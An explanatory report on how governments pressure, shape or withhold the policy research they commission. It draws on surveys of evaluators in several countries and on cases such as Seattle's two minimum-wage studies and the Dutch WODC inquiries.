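Once a study is under way, an official usually manages it. Most academics (73 per cent) thought they had about the right amount of contact with officials on their latest project, and 17 per cent thought they had too much. Those who thought they had too much produced slightly fewer supportive reports than those who were content, though chance could explain the difference. Sometimes the awkwardness came from people other than officials. One researcher had to discuss criticisms of a programme at meetings attended by people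 whose livelihoods depended on it.

Pressure was more common when researchers had written a draft. Officials asked about half of the academics for substantial changes, which the survey defined as changes affecting the interpretation of the findings or the weight given to them. Of the 89 asked, 74 per cent reached a compromise, 20 per cent made the changes and 5 per cent refused. Many said they had changed the wording but not the substance.

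One researcher's client demanded an extra set of figures four days before the deadline, expecting them to make the programme look good. When they did not, officials phoned and emailed four or five times a day to get them removed. The figures were eventually dropped from the executive summary, the only part many readers see.

Final reports were about equally likely to support the policy whether officials had asked for changes (45 per cent) or not (46 per cent). The LSE GV314 Group took this as a sign that researchers had resisted pressure. However, officials have more reason to object to critical drafts. If only 30 per cent of the drafts they objected to had been supportive at first, and the changes raised that to 45 per cent, the final figures would be the same. To find out whether this happened, somebody would have to compare the drafts with the published versions.

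A government can also delay an unwelcome report until after parliament has voted on the policy, or not publish it at all. One British academic complained that a new government had "buried" a study ordered by its predecessor among the historical research on a department's website. The Swiss federal government's standard contract terms allow it to block publication. *Die Beeinflussung in der Evaluationstätigkeit in der Schweiz* (Pleger and Sager, 2016) quotes an evaluator who thought this made clients less tempted to tamper with findings, since they could stop the report instead. That protects the researcher's integrity, but the public doesn't see the findings. The British survey may have missed some of the worst cases, because the group found most of its academics through published reports.

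### Leaning and buckling

The LSE GV314 Group classified relationships between governments and researchers by whether the government presses researchers to produce politically useful results and whether the researchers give in.

| | Researchers buckle | Researchers do not buckle |
|---|---|---|
| Government leans | Servitude | Resistance |
| Government does not lean | Docility | Collegiality |

Docile researchers guess what the client would like to hear and write it without being told, perhaps hoping for another contract. If docility were common, departments might leave experienced contractors alone because they trusted them to please. Experienced researchers did complain of too much contact somewhat less often than novices, but the difference could be due to chance, and most novices had no such complaint either.

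The group counted three signs of pressure: government had helped to set the question, the researcher had too much contact with officials, or officials had asked for changes to the draft. Among academics who reported at least two of these, 50 per cent had written supportive reports, compared with 42 per cent of the others, a difference that is not statistically significant. Overall pressure therefore had no clear link with supportive reports, although control of the question did.

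With only 173 academics in this comparison, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points. The results are therefore compatible with no effect and with pressure making a supportive report 20 points more likely. A supportive report also doesn't show that the researcher gave in to pressure, because some policies work. For that reason, the group refused to use its figures to estimate how many researchers were in each of the four categories.

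All these answers are the researchers' own accounts. Academics' reputations depend partly on appearing independent, so they may exaggerate how well they resisted pressure. They may also remember reasonable criticism as interference.

Only 4 per cent of the researchers agreed that ministers are prepared to act on social research that contradicts their own views, and 71 per cent disagreed. Some had a higher opinion of the civil servants who manage research, and said these officials protected them from colleagues in charge of the policy.

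### Evaluators in three other countries

Surveys elsewhere asked professional evaluators whether they had ever faced pressure. Morris and Clark (2013) report the American figures in *You Want Me to Do WHAT?*, and Stockmann, Meyer and Schenke (2011) report the German survey in *Unabhängigkeit von Evaluationen*. Sager's *Wissensbeschaffung in der Bundesverwaltung* (2019) compares the results with those of the Swiss survey, and Social Science Space's *Prone to Pressure* (2016) gives the figures for repeated pressure.

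| Country | Evaluators surveyed | Had met pressure | Of these, more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 950 | 42% | 70% |
| Germany | 132 | 79% | 49% |
| Switzerland | 123 | 50% | 90% |

Sager also gives a figure of 83 per cent for Britain, which seems to come from the LSE survey. It is not comparable with the others, because it includes academics whose only "pressure" was that government helped write the research question. The other three surveys also differed in their wording, so they are a poor guide to which country is worst.

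The percentages cover whole careers, not individual studies. An evaluator with a 5 per cent chance of meeting pressure in each study has a 64 per cent chance of meeting it at least once in twenty studies. Of the 42 per cent of American evaluators who had met pressure, 70 per cent had met it more than once. If pressure were spread evenly among evaluators, only about a quarter of that group would have. Some evaluators must therefore be much more exposed than others, because they do more studies, work for more difficult clients or study more sensitive subjects. One of the British academics praised one department and said of another, "I wouldn't touch them with a bargepole". *Don't tell me cause it hurts* (Pleger and Sager, 2016) found that pressure in Switzerland was more common in studies that judged a policy's results than in those meant to improve the policy.

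Evaluators report that pressure often fails. Morris and Clark's respondents thought it had led to misrepresentation in 16 per cent of episodes. They believed that in nearly 40 per cent of episodes the person pressing them knew the request was for a misrepresentation. The most common request in Switzerland was to reword a sentence that judged the policy, but 60 per cent of the Swiss evaluators who had faced pressure said that someone had asked them to distort the content of their results.

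Only about a third of the people invited to the American and Swiss surveys replied, and those with a bad experience may have been keener to reply. Some of the respondents' clients were charities or companies rather than governments.

Clients admit to some of this pressure. Schmidli, Pleger and Hadorn (2022), in *Don't you forget about me*, wrote to more than 55,000 possible clients in the United States but got only 62 usable responses, about two-fifths from the public sector. Of the 27 who answered questions about particular requests, eight had asked an evaluator to leave something out and seven had asked for a more positive presentation. The sample is far too small to show how common such requests are, but the answers make it less likely that evaluators imagined them. None of the 32 clients who answered another question recalled an evaluator accusing them of applying pressure, so some may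 have applied it without knowing.

### What happened in more than 230 British pilots

Vaganay (2014), in *Evidence-based policy or policy-based evidence?*, examined more than 230 pilots and experiments that four British departments ran between 1997 and 2010, relying mainly on documents instead of recollections. The study tested whether evaluations were less credible when the government had already committed to the reform.

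There was little sign of crude bias. Pilots generally lasted long enough to measure what they were meant to measure. Departments did not choose pilot areas mainly for being representative, but a prior commitment to the reform made no significant difference to the choice. Pilots were significantly shorter, however, when there was such a commitment. A minister who has promised a national scheme has reason to want results soon, but a short pilot is most likely to miss a policy's indirect effects. A six-month trial of a rent ceiling, for example, would record how much tenants saved but end before many landlords had sold their rental properties.

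Vaganay examined how evaluators reported disappointing results in six pilots whose main effect was not statistically significant by the usual standard. All six reports published the figures in full, and in three the evaluators plainly said that the scheme had not worked. In an evaluation of Pathways to Work, a prominent scheme for people claiming incapacity benefits, the researchers called a result significant when chance would produce one that large 9 per cent of the time, above the usual limit of 5 per cent. They argued that their survey sample was small, although it included 3,237 people.

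Six reports are too few to show how common such leniency is. Vaganay also had little access to the original plans, so the study could have missed any outcomes that departments dropped before publication. But the study and the LSE survey used different methods, and both found the clearest signs of government influence in decisions made before the research began.

### Where help becomes undue influence

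Officials know things that researchers need to know, and a study that ignores them may be useless. *Betterment, undermining, support and distortion* (Pleger and Sager, 2018) therefore classifies influence by whether it is open or subtle and whether it helps or harms the research.

| | Helps the research | Harms the research |
|---|---|---|
| Open influence | Betterment, such as pointing out that the researchers counted some participants twice | Distortion, such as asking for a more flattering conclusion |
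| Subtle influence | Support, such as supplying data early | Undermining, such as delaying a report by endlessly polishing its wording |

For doubtful cases, they suggest asking whether the client is aware of what they are doing, whether the change would make the study worse, and whether it would violate scientific standards. The more often the answer is yes, the more harmful the influence, and the question about scientific standards matters most.

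The question about awareness helps in deciding how to respond to a client, but not whether to trust a report. Many Swiss evaluators thought that clients interfered because they knew little about research. An official who honestly believes that a control group wastes money deserves an explanation more than a reprimand, but dropping the control group will mislead readers just as badly.

*Policy research under pressure*, a study of the Dutch justice ministry's research unit, uses a simpler rule, based partly on the Dutch code of research integrity. Policymakers may have a say in what researchers study, but they may not interfere with the methods or conclusions for political reasons. The rule is easy to apply, and it seems reasonable that whoever pays for a study should choose its topic. But it allows policymakers to influence the research question, and in Britain that kind of influence had the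 strongest link with favourable reports.

The Swiss Evaluation Society (SEVAL) limits that freedom. Its *Beratungsstelle FAQ* (2025) describes a client who wants to know whether climate measures have succeeded but forbids the evaluators to look at farming. Such a contract breaches the society's standards because it leaves out something essential to the answer. By the same reasoning, a ministry may ask only about the costs of a tariff, provided that the report does not judge whether the tariff was worthwhile.

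### Why order a study after deciding?

In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), the American sociologist Carol Weiss described seven ways in which people use research. One of these, as the LSE GV314 Group explains, is as political ammunition to defend a fixed position. Weiss considered this a worthy use as long as everyone has access to the evidence. Opponents can then check it, point out what it omits and answer with evidence of their own.

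This defence is good for a minister who quotes a published study but weaker for one who has shaped it. Opponents reading a report on the training scheme cannot check its results against a control group that officials never allowed. To meet Weiss's condition in such a case, the government would have to publish the contract, the original questions and any changes it requested, as well as the report.

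Research can also matter without changing the decision it was meant to inform. *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake* quotes an earlier article by Weiss, who wrote that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". For example, a minister might ignore a critical evaluation of a training scheme, but officials who read it might design the next scheme differently.

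In work on European immigration policy, the political scientist Christina Boswell offers another reason why governments order studies they do not need. Boswell argues that research gives them authority. A ministry with a large research programme looks competent to deal with its subject, whatever the results, and a study that supports a particular policy makes that policy look better founded.

A ministry that wants to look competent can tolerate critical findings and gains more from researchers who are visibly independent, while one that needs support for a particular policy has more reason to interfere with the results. The British record fits a mixture of these motives, since departments often asked for changes to drafts but also published many reports that were not positive about their policies.

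## Which governments have ordered or reshaped research to fit a policy?

Surveys of researchers show that officials often pressure them, but don't show what an official asked for in a particular study or what happened to the text afterwards. Emails, leaked drafts and public inquiries provide those details for a few studies.

### Seattle's two minimum-wage studies

In June 2014 Seattle decided to raise its minimum wage in steps from $9.47 to $15 an hour, and the city council wanted researchers to follow the effects for five years. According to the University of Washington's *Minimum Wage Study*, the city hired the university's team that December after a public call for proposals. Seattle Weekly's *Inside the Minimum Wage Data War* reports that no other team had applied.

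The team's report of July 2016 suggested that the law was slowing job growth for low-paid workers. Its lead researcher, the economist Jacob Vigdor, told a radio station that the law was a slight drag on the local economy. That autumn the team asked the council for $140,000 for 2017 and $105,000 for 2018, but the council gave it nothing. By then the city had paid the team $486,716, according to Seattle Weekly's *As Relationship Soured, City Council Stopped Funding UW Minimum Wage Research Team*. Councilmember Kshama Sawant, who has a doctorate in economics, later said that the council stopped paying because the method was flawed. In September 2016 she had written to Vigdor criticising the team's model, but said she was "not challenging the substance of your core findings", only how the team presented them. The city auditor, whose office had passed the city's money to the team, did not know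 why the council refused.

Foundations paid for the team's next paper. In May 2017, as a courtesy, the team showed a draft to the office of the mayor, Ed Murray. The team reported in the draft that the rise to $13 had reduced low-paid workers' hours so much that they were earning less than before. The mayor's office asked Michael Reich, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, to review the draft. On 20 June, six days before the Washington team published, Reich and two colleagues released their own study, in which they found that restaurant workers' pay had risen and that restaurants had not cut jobs.

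Seattle Weekly's *Emails Show Mayor's Office and Berkeley Economist Coordinated Release* describes emails the newspaper obtained through a public disclosure request. On 19 June Reich wrote that the mayor's office wanted to release the report the next day, and that "the timetable moved up over the weekend". That day was the law's third anniversary, which Murray was celebrating with visits to local businesses. One of Murray's advisers asked Reich to save any criticism of the Washington study for later, so that the good news would not "serve as a teaser" for it. The National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for higher minimum wages, paid for a public relations firm that offered the story to a reporter in advance. Seattle Weekly found nothing in the emails to suggest that Reich had manipulated data or findings.

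The front page of *Seattle's Minimum Wage Experience 2015-16* originally stated that the Berkeley team had prepared the report "at the request of the Office of the Mayor of Seattle". Somebody later removed that line from the online version. The copy in the university's archive (Reich, Allegretto and Godoey, 2017) also lacks the line, and lists the University of California and the Ford Foundation as supporters of the work.

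Reich gave a partial answer to the critics in a memo to the mayor's office, *UC Berkeley and the UW reports* (Reich, 2017), written for release on the morning the Washington team published. He wrote that the Berkeley team had no contract with the city for its report and received no payment from it. That answers the suspicion that the city bought a result, but a mayor can request a study and choose its release date without paying for it. Murray's office said it had concerns about the Washington team's methodology, according to a Seattle Times editorial quoted by The College Fix. The Berkeley team also had its own reason to study Seattle, which was the first of several cities with high minimum wages that it planned to cover.

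### Why the two studies disagreed

Both teams used the synthetic control method, but their studies differed in almost everything else. They combined places whose wages and jobs had moved like Seattle's before the law into a "synthetic Seattle", and used it to estimate what would have happened without the law.

| | University of Washington | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs covered | Jobs in all industries paying under $19 an hour, at businesses with a single site | Jobs at all pay levels in food services |
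| Data | Confidential payroll records of individuals, including hours | Public totals for jobs and pay, without hours |
| Places used for comparison | Other parts of Washington State | Counties in Washington State and elsewhere in the country |
| Main result | Hours down 9%, hourly pay up 3% | Pay up, no clear change in the number of jobs |

Working 9 per cent fewer hours for 3 per cent more an hour reduces total pay by about 6 per cent. Reilly (2017) reported in *A New Study Has Some Bad News for Backers* that the Washington team put the average loss at $125 a month. The Berkeley team could not measure hours directly. If a café cut ten workers from 40 hours a week to 36, it would lose no jobs, and because Berkeley measured weekly pay, the shorter hours would have shown up only as a smaller pay rise.

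The Washington team's $19 limit caused a different problem. If a restaurant raises a cook's pay from $18 to $20 an hour, one low-paid job disappears from the count although nobody has lost work. The synthetic Seattle should allow for this only if wages in the comparison areas were rising as fast. Seattle was booming, with unemployment at 2.6 per cent, and the team could compare it only with other parts of the same state. Reich pointed out that single-site businesses had about 6,000 fewer jobs paying under $19 in 2016 than in 2014, but about 44,000 more jobs overall.

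The Washington team also left out businesses with several sites, because the payroll records do not show which site a person works at. Reich calculated that these businesses employed 48 per cent of the city's low-paid workers. If a barista left an independent café for a better-paid job at a chain, the team would count that as a lost job. The team thought that leaving out chains made its estimate of the losses too small, because chains had said they were more likely to cut hours.

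The two teams agreed when they measured the same thing. The Washington team (Jardim, Long and colleagues, 2017) also found no effect when it counted restaurant jobs at every level of pay. Much of the public dispute was therefore about which jobs to count and whether to count hours.

The Washington results became milder over time. *Minimum Wage Increases, Wages, and Low-Wage Employment* (Jardim, Long and colleagues), a version of the working paper, put the fall in hours at 6 to 7 per cent. In a journal article five years later, Jardim, Long and colleagues (2022) also followed individual workers and compared them with similar workers elsewhere in the state. People who already had low-paid jobs in Seattle were no less likely to stay employed. Their hours fell after each increase, especially if they had little experience, but then partly recovered. By the end of the period they were earning $10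 to $12 a week more. The researchers found no statistically significant change in the total pay of low-wage jobs, and conceded that their citywide comparison probably overstates the loss of employment.

The headline claim that low-paid workers lost $125 a month therefore did not hold up, but some of the negative findings did. According to the American Economic Association's summary, about 10 per cent fewer newcomers entered low-paid work in Seattle than in the synthetic control after the second increase. A count of jobs may not show this drop, because employers who lose fewer workers also need to hire fewer. The Berkeley team's main result has held up for food services. In *Are Local Minimum Wages Too High, and How Could We Even Know?*, Nadler, Allegretto and colleagues (2019) studied that industry in six cities, including Seattle, and found higher earnings and no significant loss of jobs.

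Murray's office promoted a competent study and had reasonable objections to the other one. It was still selective, because it applied those objections only to the study it disliked and for a week gave the public only the favorable findings.

### The Dutch cannabis studies

The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security has its own research centre, the WODC. It is formally independent, has about 100 staff, and publishes some 90 reports a year, most of them by outside researchers it hires. In December 2017 the television programme Nieuwsuur accused senior officials of manipulating the centre's research on cannabis.

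Dutch "coffeeshops" may sell small amounts of cannabis, but the state prosecutes owners for buying their supplies. In 2010 a new government planned to turn coffeeshops into private clubs for residents of the Netherlands. Its successor dropped the clubs but kept the residents-only rule. The WODC produced two reports on these rules and commissioned a third on whether international law would allow the state to permit cannabis growing. DutchNews.nl's *Justice ministry manipulated studies into cannabis policy, says Nieuwsuur* reports the programme's claims that officials got research questions deleted and unwelcome conclusions altered, and that one official wrote of the conclusions that "we cannot accept" them as they stood. The programme relied on internal documents and a 2014 complaint by a WODC researcher. The minister, Ferdinand Grapperhaus, replied that officials must not involve themselves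 in the outcome of research, and appointed three committees of inquiry.

The third committee finished first. In *De melding terecht* ("The report was justified"), Verhulp, Nauta and Wind (2018) examined only what had happened to the complaint. They concluded that the researcher had made it in good faith and with good reason, and that neither the centre's director nor the ministry's top civil servant had handled it with proper care. The researcher had asked to remain anonymous because she feared reprisals, so a manager put her letter in her personnel file and, at her request, did nothing more.

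The first committee read thousands of emails and successive drafts to determine whether officials had distorted the studies. Onderzoekscommissie WODC I's *Betrouwbaar onderzoek* (2018) ("Reliable research") examined 16 incidents and found improper conduct in three, all involving the study on international law. A manager at the ministry had pressed too hard and too long for a particular institute to get the contract, which went to Radboud University instead. An official had passed a confidential draft chapter to her superior. The official had also pressed the researchers to remove a passage explaining what the study had not covered, because she expected critics to seize on the words "harm reduction" and demand new research. The researchers deleted only those words and later called the deletion sensible.

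The committee concluded that all three reports were careful and reliable, and found no sign that anyone had steered their results on the minister's behalf. The whistleblower replied that the reports were reliable because she had insisted on scientific standards.

The inquiry was most lenient about a change to one of the coffeeshop reports. A supervisory committee of outside experts and officials had already approved the summary when a ministry manager complained to the WODC's director, who told the researcher to change a passage. She refused, and the inquiry found that he then treated her badly. After a colleague mediated, she rewrote the passage. The inquiry did not consider the change improper, because the director was responsible for the centre's own research and the new wording reflected more fairly what the people interviewed had said. That may well be right, but the inquiry judged largely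 by whether each person had kept to their role, so it could approve a change that began with a complaint from the ministry, as long as the complaint went through the director.

### Court fees and other studies

The second committee, Onderzoekscommissie WODC II, looked beyond cannabis in *Ongemakkelijk onderzoek* ("Uncomfortable research", 2019). It set up a hotline, interviewed staff, ran a survey and reconstructed four disputed studies from emails and other documents. One of the studies evaluated a law on court fees.

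The evaluators said one aim of the law was to discourage needless appeals, since the minister had defended the fees to parliament partly on those grounds. Officials objected that this was at most a side effect. They were preparing a bill to raise fees again, and the inquiry thought a critical evaluation could weaken support for it. In July 2013 one official wrote that the ministry would in any case try to undermine the results on this point in its public response. The evaluators offered to describe both views of the law's aims in the report, but the ministry and the WODC's own managers refused. That December the WODC's director and a manager at the Council for the Judiciary, which was also involved in the study, struck out the disputed aim. The evaluators protested that this threatened the validity of the research and broke the Dutch code of scientific conduct.

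In June 2014 everyone accepted a compromise much like the one the evaluators had offered a year earlier. The report would describe both views without judging between them, and neither view would affect its account of the law's results. The evaluation appeared in 2017, after the government had withdrawn its bill on fees. Staff changes and personal circumstances caused much of the delay, but in early 2015 an official told the centre that the ministry was in no hurry, "given the political developments".

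The officials had grounds for their position, since legislators often mention effects of a law that are not its aims, and the inquiry accepted that both sides had substantive reasons. One official opposed dropping the question of the law's effects because that would look like hiding them. How the dispute was conducted is harder to defend. When the ministry was considering ending the study, a member of the WODC's staff asked it to wait because the director was going to "take measures" against the researcher.

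In the survey, 15 of the 51 WODC researchers who replied (29.4 per cent) said that they had experienced unwanted influence from ministry officials in the previous two years. So did 23 per cent of outside researchers and 23.9 per cent of members of supervisory committees, according to *Policy research under pressure*, an article based on this inquiry. The survey had invited 96 WODC researchers. If none of the 45 who did not reply had experienced such influence, the true share would be 16 per cent, and if all of them had, it would be 63 per cent.

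The survey defined unwanted influence as pressure so strong that a researcher decides to change the design or result of a study against their own judgement. Yet 60.9 per cent of WODC researchers who were asked about the outcome said they had refused to make any changes. Many respondents must therefore have counted pressure they had resisted. They may also have under-reported changing results. Only 3 per cent of WODC researchers admitted to doing so for policy reasons, but 9 per cent of outside researchers and 9.7 per cent of committee members said they had seen WODC researchers do it, though these two groups could have been describing the same few incidents.

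Onderzoekscommissie WODC II thought undue influence had probably affected at least a few studies, mostly on politically sensitive subjects. For policy reasons, officials had got questions or methods changed during the research, conclusions adjusted or publication postponed. The committee found no sign that this had happened on a large scale. Its conclusion is compatible with the first committee's finding that three particular reports were sound.

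Officials interviewed for the inquiry saw much of this as ordinary work. One called suggested changes to the text "a normal type of interaction", and another thought that researchers should be able to withstand the pressure. A third said that a ministry has to sell its message to parliament, so it presents the findings that support its conclusion and leaves out others. The ministry could also misrepresent research without changing a report. It once announced that its approach to serious crime had reduced reoffending, citing a WODC report whose authors had found no such link.

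### What the ministry changed

Before 2017 the WODC's main protection was a protocol that banned direct orders to change research. Fewer than a quarter of the centre's researchers knew its contents. Officials also hardly needed to give orders, because they could suggest a revision "for methodological reasons" or invite a junior researcher to a meeting with a senior director.

After the inquiries, the ministry wrote the WODC's independence into a ministerial regulation and moved the centre to a separate building. The WODC got a new director and adopted the national code of research integrity. As a rule, only one policy official may now sit on a study's supervisory committee, and the ministry's policy departments must commission outside scientific research through the WODC instead of hiring researchers themselves.

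An independent adviser, Paul 't Hart, followed the changes for two years. His final report in 2021, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Terug Naar Gezond Verstand en het Goede Gesprek* ("Back to common sense and good conversation"), found no new cases of improper influence. WODC staff felt they could rely on the rules if they needed to, though some said that a few officials still behaved as if they had never heard of them. Some officials had become nervous about talking to researchers at all, which could make studies less useful. The report also warned that the ministry's many agencies could still commission research directly, often without clear safeguards. An official who wants a compliant study could therefore try to get one through an agency.

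### Withheld drafts in Washington and London

In March 2017 President Trump ordered a report on the long-term costs of admitting refugees to the United States. That September The New York Times published a draft from the Department of Health and Human Services. The draft counted the taxes refugees paid as well as the services they used, and found that between 2005 and 2014 they had contributed $63 billion more than they cost. The administration instead used a three-page report that gave only costs. It put spending by the department's main programmes at about $3,300 a year for each refugee, compared with $2,500 for the average resident.

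Both sets of figures could be accurate. Suppose a refugee costs the government 3,300 and pays 4,000 in tax, while the average resident costs 2,500. The refugee costs 800 more than the average resident but still brings the government a net gain of 700. A department spokeswoman said that whoever leaked the draft had an ideological agenda, and that refugees were not a net benefit to the economy. The short report contained no revenue figures to support the second claim. However, the president had asked about costs, so officials could say they had answered the question. In 2024, under a different president, the department published a fuller study covering 2005 to 2019, which again found a net gain.

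In August 2016 the BBC programme Newsnight reported that the British government was suppressing an evaluation it had commissioned of its Troubled Families programme. The programme, launched after riots in 2011, paid English councils for each family they "turned around", for instance by getting a parent into work or a child back to school. Ministers reported success with about 99 per cent of nearly 118,000 families, but that figure involved no comparison group. The evaluation used one and found no significant effect on most outcomes. The department running the programme replied that there was not yet a final report, and published the evaluation in October 2016. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee later called the delay unacceptable. An evaluation of the programme's second phase found that fewer children went into care, so the failure may have been specific to the early years.

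The other paper was about migrants and jobs. In 2012 the government's Migration Advisory Committee had estimated that every 100 extra migrants from outside the European Union were associated with 23 fewer British-born people in work. Theresa May, then home secretary, quoted the figure in a speech defending tighter controls. Officials in two departments later reviewed the research and found little evidence that migrants displaced British workers when the economy was strong, but some evidence that they did in a downturn. Newsnight reported in March 2014 that the government was holding the review back, and the government published it within days. It denied suppressing the review and said the work had not been finished. Outsiders would find that hard to disprove, because a review can always be checked further. Both papers, though, were published soon after public exposure.

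### Forecasts for sports stadiums

Local politicians who want to subsidise a stadium can usually cite a forecast of jobs and tax revenue, often from consultants working for the team or its supporters. Such a forecast can mislead even if its figures are correct. Suppose fans do spend the predicted 100 million a year at a new stadium. If they would otherwise have spent 80 million of that at local restaurants and cinemas, the city gains only 20 million in new spending. It could even end up poorer. If 70 per cent of spending at those businesses stays in the city, it would have kept 56 million of the 80 million. If half of stadium spending goes to players and owners who live elsewhere, the city keeps only 50 million of the 100 million.

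*The Impact of Professional Sports Franchises and Venues on Local Economies* (Bradbury, Coates and Humphreys, 2024) reviews decades of independent studies and finds that stadiums have little effect on local incomes or jobs, too little to justify the usual subsidies.

Cobb County, near Atlanta, put about $300 million into a baseball stadium that opened in 2017. The following year, a study commissioned by the local chamber of commerce, which supported the project, estimated that the stadium would bring in nearly $19 million a year for public budgets. J. C. Bradbury, an economist at a university in the same county, estimated from later tax and property records that the county was losing roughly $15 million a year. The two estimates differ partly in how much nearby development they credit to the stadium. Supporters reply that the surrounding offices and shops would not have come without it, and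 no one can observe what the developers would have done otherwise.

In 2023, Nevada approved up to $380 million in public support for a Las Vegas baseball stadium after a consultant working with the team presented forecasts to legislators. Las Vegas attracts many more outside visitors than a typical suburb, so the usual objection about local spending may be weaker there. Nobody can measure the result until the stadium has been open for some years, and the state will have spent the money by then.

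### Why exposed cases cannot show how common the practice is

Governments also publish research that contradicts their policies. In the 1990s the US Congress began funding programmes that taught teenagers to abstain from sex until marriage, and ordered an evaluation. The research firm Mathematica randomly assigned more than 2,000 young people either to one of four programmes or to a control group. About half of each group later reported that they had abstained, so the programmes had made no difference. The Department of Health and Human Services released the report in 2007, under a president who supported such teaching. Seattle's team likewise published its discouraging 2016 report while the city was still paying it. Such cases attract less attention because no one has to leak the findings.

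We therefore cannot work out how often governments distort research by counting scandals. The public would hear of ten cases if officials distorted 20 studies and outsiders discovered half of them, or if officials distorted 1,000 and outsiders discovered 1 per cent. We would also need to know how many studies governments commission, and few governments publish a complete list.

The cases that become public also differ from those that do not. For a case to become public, somebody has to object, keep the documents and take a risk, which is most likely when the subject is politically sensitive and the pressure is crude. If a researcher quietly agrees to change a conclusion, neither side has a reason to complain. *Policy research under pressure* calls the WODC an extreme case, in which a public inquiry exposed influence that usually stays invisible. Even there, the second committee chose its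 four studies because interviewees had mentioned them as possible examples of undue influence, so those studies are a poor guide to the centre's other reports.

Open governments can look worse than secretive ones because more of their conduct becomes public. Reporters learned about the mayor's timetable in Seattle because the law let them request the emails, and the Dutch committees could read thousands of messages because the minister gave them access. In a country without such a law or such access, the public would probably not have learned of the same conduct.
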